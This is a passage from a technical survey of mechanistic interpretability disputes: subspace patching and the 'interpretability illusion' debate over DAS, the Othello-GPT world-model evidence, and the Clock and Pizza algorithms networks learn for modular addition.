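Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, accepted that such directions exist and would often turn up in MLP layers. They rejected the word "illusion", arguing that these are facts about how networks represent information and that a good method should be able to discover them.

Their central argument uses the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues had tested directions by removing the disconnected part and checking whether the effect survived. Wu and colleagues applied this test to unit 3, the direction that everyone agrees carries the signal. The output ignores more than unit 1. It also ignores any change that lowers unit 2 by 1 and raises unit 3 by 2, because $2 \times (-1) + 2 = 0$. Unit 3, written as (0, 0, 1), therefore has a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2).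 Patching 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives

$$1 + \big[(4, 0, 4) \cdot (0, 0.4, 0.2)\big] \times (2 \times 0.4 + 0.2) = 1.8$$

The full direction gives 5, so only 0.8 of the change of 4, or 20%, is left. By this test, the obviously right direction counts as an illusion.

They argue that this is normal. A network's inputs make its activations vary in certain directions, and training does not force this variation to avoid the directions that later weights ignore. In the toy network, activations vary along (1, 0, 1), which lies partly in the ignored directions. A direction that follows the real variation will usually contain a disconnected part, so finding one is not a sign of a mistake.

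The number 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), unscaled. Its length is about 0.45, while the patch formula assumes a length of 1. Scaled to length 1, the direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives the hidden activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so the obviously right direction passes the test with no loss. This contradicts a footnote in which Wu and colleagues say that scaling it up, as the original code did, would make the loss even larger.

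Removing the disconnected part cannot separate the right direction from the wrong one in the toy network, because the connected part of the mix of units 1 and 2 points the same way as unit 3's. With scaling, both directions keep their full effect. Without scaling, the mix keeps 40% and unit 3 keeps 20%. The test has more information to use in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

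The full version of the original paper similarly concedes that the hidden layer can be rotated so that the mix takes over the role of unit 3 and the other two directions become a disconnected and dormant pair. Wu and colleagues describe the network as containing the same information twice, as in $x - x + x$, with neither copy more real than the other. Makelov and colleagues answer that such a rotation in a transformer would have to blend an MLP layer with the residual stream, and these do different jobs. In the toy network, this amounts to treating units 1 and 2 as an MLP layer and unit 3 as the stream that bypasses it. Patching both MLP units at once then gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, the same as without the patch. The disagreement is largely about whether an explanation has to respect the boundaries between components.

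Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation to measure an illusion against. They also admit that MLP 8 might contain two real signals that cancel, but they find this unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights and because strong features that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. It would also be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating components took part in every task.

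### Whether 4.2% is a finding

Wu and colleagues also questioned the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the learned direction in MLP 8 flipped only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these prompts right. Their own DAS experiments routinely score much higher, such as around 85% for a reasoning task in Alpaca, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. They interpret the 4.2% as "a failure to find any relevant structure", which would mean DAS correctly indicated that MLP 8 had none.

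The 46.7% comes from a measure that they consider misleading. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference but changes nothing that matters. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 small gives the right name a much larger lead than in that example. Its average logit difference on the test prompts is about 3.3, which makes the right name roughly 27 times as likely as the wrong one, so removing nearly half is a substantial shift. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so a single component could matter a great deal without flipping the answer. A researcher who ranks components by how much of the logit difference a patch removes would have been misled about MLP 8, while one who requires a high share of flipped answers would have claimed nothing about it.

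The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this only requires DAS to find a direction that makes the model return the other prompt's answer, and many directions could do that. They would instead train on many facts and test on others. The experiment shows that such directions exist in many layers, as the link to ROME requires, but it does not show that DAS would mislead someone who used it as intended.

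They also trained DAS at seven places in GPT-2 small. A single direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream after layer 8 but only 4% in the MLP neurons, which agrees with the original measurements. In the attention layer's output, the rate was 48%. It was 0% for every single head in layer 8, but leaving out head 6 or head 10, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer, lowered the rate the most. The position signal therefore seems to need several heads together.

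### One author on both sides

Geiger, who developed DAS, signed the reply and also co-authored the ICLR 2024 version of the original paper by Makelov and colleagues. The longer December 2023 version lists only Makelov, Lange and Nanda as authors, and thanks Geiger for help with the writing and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative".

The two versions report the same GPT-2 measurements, and both have "illusion" in the title. The conference version adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset, which is close to the reply's criticism of the fact experiment. On fact editing, its main text includes the proof that every patch has a matching edit but omits the approximation of ROME by a subspace operation. It also omits the rotated version of the toy network and the long defence of the word "illusion". The toy network has a weight of −2 instead of 2, which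 only changes the sign in the misleading mix.

It is easier to understand why Geiger co-authored both papers given how much they agree on. Both accept that a subspace patch can work through a route the model does not normally use, and both find the position signal in the residual stream and almost none of it in MLP 8.

### Maps that are too flexible, and activations that are too strange

Researchers later examined how far the problem extends beyond MLP neurons. DAS looks for a variable by rotating the activations, a restricted kind of translation between the network and the hypothesized algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. A perfect score would then not be evidence about how the network works, because the translation could do the computation itself. DAS avoids this extreme case by using only rotations,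 but Sutter and colleagues noted that even a linear translation can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the translation may be learning the task.

Grant and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary patching, DAS and other common interventions regularly produce activations unlike any that the model has on real inputs. Some of this divergence is harmless because later layers ignore it. It becomes harmful when it activates hidden pathways that produce the expected answer in a way the model never uses without the intervention. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim, since someone who only wants to control the model may not care which pathway produced the answer. Grant and colleagues left open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

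Testing any method for doing so requires cases with a known answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting pathways in four language models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. The basic planted unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays silent until an intervention produces something unusual. Switching the planted units off shows whether a successful patch depended on them.

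On a task of choosing "he" or "she", they trained DAS directions in models with planted pathways. The planted units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of successful patches, depending on the model and the type of pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin in at most 7% of successful patches in GPT-2 small, but in 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures exclude pathways built from neurons that never leave their normal range, which DAS used much less often.

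Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place. Patching there protects against signals that bypass the patch, but evidently not against a strange activation switching on a later pathway.

Checking how unusual the patched activation looked did not distinguish planted pathways from the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, successful patches through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than those through the model's own mechanism. A better test was to force later neurons back into the range they have on real inputs with the same answer and measure how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well for most planted pathways but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

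Liu and Chen are clear that planted pathways show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, not how often real models contain one. In unmodified models, the neuron-range test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions on any task. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions, the test flagged about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, though they call these only candidates. The 0.8% figure is reassuring for DAS in the residual stream on simple tasks. But the test did not cover the MLP neurons in which Makelov and colleagues found their effect, and it would miss nearly all pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range.

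### When a part does more than the whole

The dispute began with two figures for MLP 8, 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole layer. A similar gap appears on CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a given location and involves no training. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used whole-state patching as their reference and asked whether the excess comes from the network or from the method.

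Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, meaning how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. To a first approximation, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects equal $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with $\Delta = (1, 0)$.

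| | $w = (1, 1)$ | $w = (0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 1 | 0 |
| Best single direction | 1.207 | 0.5 |
| Direction at right angles to it | −0.207 | −0.5 |

With $w = (1, 1)$, the variable lies exactly along (1, 0), and patching along (1, 0) has an effect of 1. The best direction has a larger effect because it tilts towards $w$, but it therefore isolates the variable less cleanly. The column for $w = (0, 1)$ shows the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues. The output depends only on (0, 1), along which the activation does not change, because the activation changes only along (1, 0). Patching along an equal mix of the two directions still has an effect of 0.5.

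How far a method goes in this direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which rewards larger effects until the desired answer is nearly certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a version trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input. At the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching has exactly that effect, cross-entropy produced effects far above the target across 14 models, while the matching version came close to it. On film reviews in six small models, for instance, cross-entropy gave 2.0 to 4.8 times the target. Earlier in the network, cross-entropy exceeded whole-state patching at most of the places they tested, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. Changing the training objective removed most of the excess there too.

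Their result also applies to the direction that Makelov and colleagues presented as a success. Replacing the whole residual stream removed 123.6% of the logit difference, while replacing only the learned direction removed 140.7%, and a trained 100-dimensional subspace removed 190%. Makelov and colleagues had trained DAS to push the logit difference as far as possible, and that kind of goal produces such an excess. The direction they derived from the name movers' attention, without DAS, removed 111.5%, less than the whole stream. The other checks still support the learned direction, but its 17-point excess over the whole stream is not evidence for it.

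Patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole component even if the direction isn't spurious. The component might contain two real mechanisms that oppose each other, as name mover heads and negative name mover heads do, and patching only one of them would also have a larger effect. The mathematics is an approximation for small changes, and Tanyel and Ayvaz studied the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. Their claim covers only the size of the effect, which isn't enough to distinguish a cleaner direction from one that training has pushed too far.

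The idea that the subspace with the largest effect is the best supported has mostly not held up. Both sides accept the measurements, and neither believes that GPT-2 small uses MLP 8 to determine which name came first. Researchers still disagree about whether the directions found there are illusions or unused structure that a method ought to reveal, and nobody has measured how often DAS relies on such directions in unmodified models when the individual neurons look normal. The claim that a successful DAS patch locates a variable the model uses is therefore *disputed*. The evidence for it is much stronger when the patch is in the residual stream, works on new examples, has an effect not much larger than that of replacing the whole activation, and agrees with what the surrounding components read and write.

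## Othello-GPT and the claim of a learned world model

Disputes about GPT-2 are hard to settle partly because nobody knows in advance what the model should represent. The board game Othello avoids this problem because a short program can compute the exact position after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and looked for a representation of the board inside it. They wanted to know whether such networks only memorize surface statistics or build "world models", which they described as understandable models of the process that produces the training sequences. Their network, Othello-GPT, became the best-known evidence for world models.

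### Reading and editing the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show each disc's current colour.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which players can move, and it was trained only to predict the next move. Li and colleagues trained one version on expert games drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the synthetic one, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule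 out memorization, they trained another version without games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate that never fell below 20% on the synthetic version, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7% on the synthetic version and 9.4% on the championship version.

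A non-linear probe may compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the network, a caution that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats about this experiment. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the probes on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. The non-linear probes had an error rate of about 25% there, so they could not compute the board from just any activations. The trained network might still have done part of the computation and the probe the rest.

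Li and colleagues also used gradient descent to change the model's activations at the last move until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different state, and repeated this in each later layer. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves in the edited position and counted the wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

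These edits are better evidence than the subspace patches in the last section, because the probes learned only to read the board, not to change the output. It is not obvious why such an edit would produce the right set of legal moves unless later layers use what the probe reads. However, Li and colleagues tried different starting layers and reported the best one.

They concluded that the network maintains a representation of the board, which "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

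### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the synthetic version again, this time labelling each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours").

In a short example game, Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, White plays C6 and Black plays D6. Each move changes the colour of the disc on D5, while E5 stays black and E4 stays white.

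| After | Next to move | E5 (black) | E4 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black C5 | White | yours | mine |
| White C6 | Black | mine | yours |
| Black D6 | White | yours | mine |

Suppose that the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours" along one direction for each square. The value for E5 is then −1, +1, −1, although the disc is black all along. A linear probe for colour would need a positive weight on this direction when Black is about to move and a negative one when White is, but it has only one weight. Telling the probe whose turn it is does not help. If $r$ is the stored value and $t$ is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, then

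$$\text{colour} = r \times t$$

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, so it cannot form this product, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

| Probe | Labels | Squares right, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common state of that square at that move) | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
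| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The 75% is about what one would expect from a probe that cannot read colours. According to Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" is right for about 53% of squares. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would therefore score about 0.53 + 0.47/2, or 76%. Recognizing empty squares is easy, because a square is empty until its token appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after just the first attention layer.

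They also used a simpler method to edit the model's representation of the board, adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the original method, and removing a disc gave 0.02, compared with 0.11. As in the original experiment, the edit had to cover several layers to work.

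The recoding is natural in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once it refers to "my" discs and "yours". Nanda and colleagues cite the original labels as an example of the danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Li and colleagues had varied the power of the probe but not the labels, so the failure of their linear probes could mean either that the network did not represent the board linearly or that the labels were wrong.

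Nanda and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier paper, and both papers find that the network represents the board. But the earlier claim that this representation is essentially non-linear did not hold up. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) obtained nearly the same accuracy using linear probes on a converted copy of the network, with 99.4% to 99.5% in its last three layers on 1,000 new games.

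### Many local rules

If Othello-GPT first worked out the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first. The trend was similar when they required the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make each move legal.

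The model still used its internal representation of the board late in the game, since editing that representation then gave 0.112 errors per case, compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggested that several circuits predict legal moves, and that simpler ones may be enough once most squares are full.

jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reported on a project in a training programme with Neel Nanda that went further. The team's best guess was that the model computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule in the first two layers says that if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct it. The probes' readings for individual squares also went up and down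 from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

The team had more systematic evidence about how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. A move to G1, for example, is legal if an unbroken line of opposing discs leads from G1 to one of the player's own. The board has 1,036 such patterns. In layers 4 to 6, individual neurons that respond to patterns for a single move detected 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines how many occurrences a neuron catches with how often it is right when it fires, and a perfect score is 1. Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there reduce the probability of legal moves.

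This evidence is stronger for the step from board to moves than for how the model computes the board, where the team described in detail only one rule for who owns a disc. Ablations also have a small effect on average, perhaps because several neurons cover the same move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* is an interim report, and the team said it could not rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm.

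It is less clear that local rules count against a world model. Commenters on the report pointed out that the obvious procedure, updating the board after every move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has only eight layers. A transformer also cannot compute the board after each move from the finished board before it, because that earlier board is ready only in a late layer. Many local checks that run in parallel and correct one another may therefore be close to the best this architecture can do. One commenter added that even a standard circuit for adding numbers looks like many simple logical operations to someone who doesn't know the rule that generates it. It is still an open question whether the rules together produce the right board, and answering it requires testing the model's behaviour across many positions.

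### Tests of coherence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced such tests. It first showed that a low rate of illegal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In a simplified version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. With columns 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives every column the same probability makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

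Their tests compare whole continuations of a game instead of single moves.

- Compression: if two different openings lead to the same board, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two openings lead to different boards, the model should allow the continuations that are legal on one board and illegal on the other only after the right opening.

Distinction is scored by precision, the share of the differences the model makes that are real, and recall, the share of real differences that the model makes. The table combines these scores with figures from Li and colleagues.

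| | Synthetic games | Championship games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top prediction | 0.01% | 5.17% | 93.29% |
| Squares wrong, best non-linear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The version trained on synthetic games passes these tests, which are not easy. Transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes chose a legal next turn nearly every time, but they scored between 0.05 and 0.50 on compression.

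The first two rows of the table suggest that the existing measures already showed a clear difference between the two Othello models, although Vafa and colleagues say those measures made the models look similar. An error rate of 9.4% amounts to about six wrong squares per board, and the championship version makes illegal moves about 500 times as often as the synthetic one. The new tests therefore made a known difference much more visible.

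The compression score of 0.00 also overstates the failure. For each pair of openings, the test samples 30 continuations of one opening and scores 0 if the model rejects any of them after the other. A move counts as rejected if the model gives it a probability below 1%. In the synthetic games, all legal moves were about equally likely and there were at most 60 squares to choose from, so each legal move gets more than 1%. Experts hardly ever play some legal moves, so the championship version may give them probabilities close to the threshold, where a tiny difference in probability between the two openings would count as an error.

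Vafa and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on the threshold. They let each model play out games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of the moves, 97% of the synthetic version's games were still entirely legal, compared with 5% of the championship version's. The championship version evidently does not track the board reliably outside the kind of positions that experts reach.

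### What the network learns from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test, which they called an inductive bias probe. A network that has learned the rules of a domain should use them when it learns a related task from little data. The probe assigns each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on a small sample of positions, and records its predictions on the rest. Repeating this with many sets of labels gives two measures.

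$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{same board}\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{different boards}\big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two lists of moves and $\hat m$ is the fine-tuned network's prediction. Both metrics are necessary because a network that gives the same answer for everything has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Unlike a linear probe, the method does not depend on how the researcher describes the board, whether in terms of "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours", because it only checks whether two positions are the same.

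The Othello networks generalized only weakly according to the board, and tended instead to generalize according to the set of legal next moves. Two boards with different discs can have the same legal moves, and a network that generalizes this way will apply a label learned for one to the other.

This does not show that the board is missing. A network that kept only the list of legal next moves could not have scored 1.00 on distinction recall, because two boards with the same next moves usually allow different games later. If the networks in the two studies are alike, it is more likely that they contain the board but that fine-tuning relies first on whatever is most prominent in the activations. Training rewards legal next moves directly, which should make them prominent. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports this account, tracing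 the bias to the part of the training signal that rewards features useful for the next token. It attributes the rest of the board representation partly to "pre-caching", in which a network computes something early because later predictions need it.

The finding still bears on whether a network trained on sequences will apply the underlying rules to new problems. Even when researchers can read a variable from a network with 99% accuracy and use it to control the output, the network may not use that variable when it learns something new.

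### More models, but a weaker test

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reply that the evidence for a world model is considerably stronger than before. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% with synthetic games and between 21.9% and 37.2% with championship games.

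These figures show that learning to play legally does not depend on one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard's main argument, however, is that the models learned the same features of the board. As evidence, they fitted a linear map from one model's final activations to another's and measured cosine similarities of 69% to 97% after the mapping (the abstract says "up to 99%").

That conclusion does not follow, because the test compares the models only with each other, not with a board. Two models could also agree because both encode the last move or the number of moves played. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games, and after that much synthetic data the models made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between two models that made illegal moves about a third of the time, so what they share cannot be an accurate grasp of the rules.

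### Definitions of "world model"

Much of the disagreement comes from the term itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition based on probing. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data the network receives about it, and $f_1$ the part of the network up to some layer. The layer contains a world model if

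$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world, such as the board, and $g$ is a simple function, such as a linear probe. They then add conditions to rule out trivial cases. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the synthetic version of Othello-GPT.

| Term | Condition | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads the description from the input | Met for who owns a disc, but not for which squares are empty |
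| Emergent | No simple function reads it from the output | Probably met, since different boards can share the same legal moves |
| Causal | The description determines some aspect of the output | Met, according to the editing experiments |
| Causally complete | The description determines the whole output | Doubtful, given the late-game shortcuts |

The equation only has to hold approximately, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network can combine a world model with other methods. They cite Othello-GPT as a network that has a world model and also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". All three worked on the 2022 paper, so their definition unsurprisingly accommodates its result, but the conditions are specific enough for others to check.

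Their definition deliberately concerns a network's internals. They find it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it plays perfectly by looking up every possible game in a table. That program would pass the behavioural test of Vafa, Chen and colleagues, under which a network recovers a world exactly when it allows the sequences that the world allows. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses a stricter definition than either, requiring the internal state to change over time roughly as the real state does. Othello-GPT may not meet this requirement, because it recomputes the board at each move instead of updating the previous one, although the same paper counts it as an example of an internal representation of the board.

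The championship version fails the coherence tests, yet a non-linear probe classifies about 91% of its board squares correctly, so whether it has a world model depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it works only for some states of the world. The term might fit a network that tracks the board in expert games but loses track after an unusual move. Applying it to the championship version would require evidence that the network's board representation is accurate and causally affects its predictions in expert positions in particular.

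Recent papers still interpret Othello-GPT differently. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses it as an example of a system that learned a hidden internal model of the rules and the board. "Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features" describes the later evidence as more pessimistic. Others are looking for structure that the standard probes leave out. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that separate linear probes can decode the board but treat each combination of square and owner as unrelated to the rest, although squares and colours are distinct concepts.

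The claim that the board is encoded non-linearly is *contradicted*, since linear probes succeeded once the labels were changed. The claim that Othello-GPT learned a world model is *disputed*. For the version trained on synthetic games, there is good evidence that the board can be decoded, that it affects the predicted moves, and that play is consistent with it. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to count as a world model, given that the network computes the board by local rules and does not rely on it when learning new tasks.

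## Modular addition and the claim of one learned algorithm

Adding two numbers modulo $p$ means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. The task is simple enough that researchers can write down candidate algorithms and check them on every possible input, whereas a network could apply the rules of Othello in too many ways to list. Modular addition has become a standard test of universality, the claim that different networks trained on the same task learn the same features or algorithm.

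### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113. Its input was the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

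Nanda and colleagues claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm the network had learned. Let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ is called a frequency.

1. The embedding places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ at $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the angle of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

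$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 when $c$ is right and lower otherwise.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

On the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The first product formula gives $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$ and the second gives $(-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$. The point $(0.5, 0.87)$ is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Answer 2 scores 1, answer 3 scores 0.87 and answer 8 scores −1.

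The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At $k = 14$ modulo 113, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At $k = 35$ the same answer scores −0.990. An answer off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), so the network needs a third. This one used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

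Several results supported the claim. The matrix that maps neurons to logits could be reproduced almost exactly with sine and cosine waves at the five frequencies. Along each of the ten directions this matrix uses, $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ explained over 90% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

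Nanda and colleagues also followed the algorithm through training by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss on the training pairs with only those five removed. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs without using these frequencies. It then built up the algorithm until about epoch 9,400, while its loss on new pairs stayed high. That loss fell suddenly only afterwards, as the memorized solution disappeared.

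### How far the first result reached

This evidence for an algorithm is stronger than the evidence for most circuits in language models. Nanda and colleagues also repeated parts of the analysis on four more random seeds and on 27 networks with other primes, amounts of data, numbers of layers or kinds of regularization. They concluded that every network that generalized and was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used "some variation" of the algorithm. But all of these networks had ordinary attention, in which the attention given to each of the two numbers depends on the input, and this is the part of a transformer best suited to multiplying.

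Nanda and colleagues' own analysis of the main network shows that attention did only some of the multiplying. Two of the four heads multiplied, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two had opposite attention patterns that cancelled, so together they passed on the sum of the two embeddings. At the other three frequencies, the products must therefore have come from the MLP layer. They described that layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons computed the outputs from the inputs.

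### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which always gives both numbers equal weight. Constant attention can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them. The networks with constant attention still reached 100% accuracy, using an algorithm the researchers called the Pizza.

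The Pizza starts from the average of the two points on the circle. Since $\cos x + \cos y = 2\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\cos\frac{x+y}{2}$, and similarly for sines, the average is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This point lies on a line at half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. The MLP layer then has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. The score for answer $c$ becomes

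$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor comes from averaging, and no symmetric weighted sum of the two embeddings can avoid it. The table shows three pairs that each add up to 2 on the 12-hour clock.

| Pair | Distance of average from centre | Clock scores for 2 and 3 | Pizza scores for 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0.87 | 1 and 0.87 |
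| 8 and 6 | 0.87 | 1 and 0.87 | 0.87 and 0.75 |
| 10 and 4 | 0 | 1 and 0.87 | 0 and 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite on the clock, so the average of their positions is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the answer. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones cause almost the same problem. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

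Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embedding. With one circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of all pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a-b$. For each isolated circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

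### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, using the average cosine similarity of the two gradients. It equals 1 if the logit depends only on the average of the embeddings. It was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock network. The Pizza network's high value is weak evidence by itself, because constant attention treats the two embeddings almost identically whatever the network learns.

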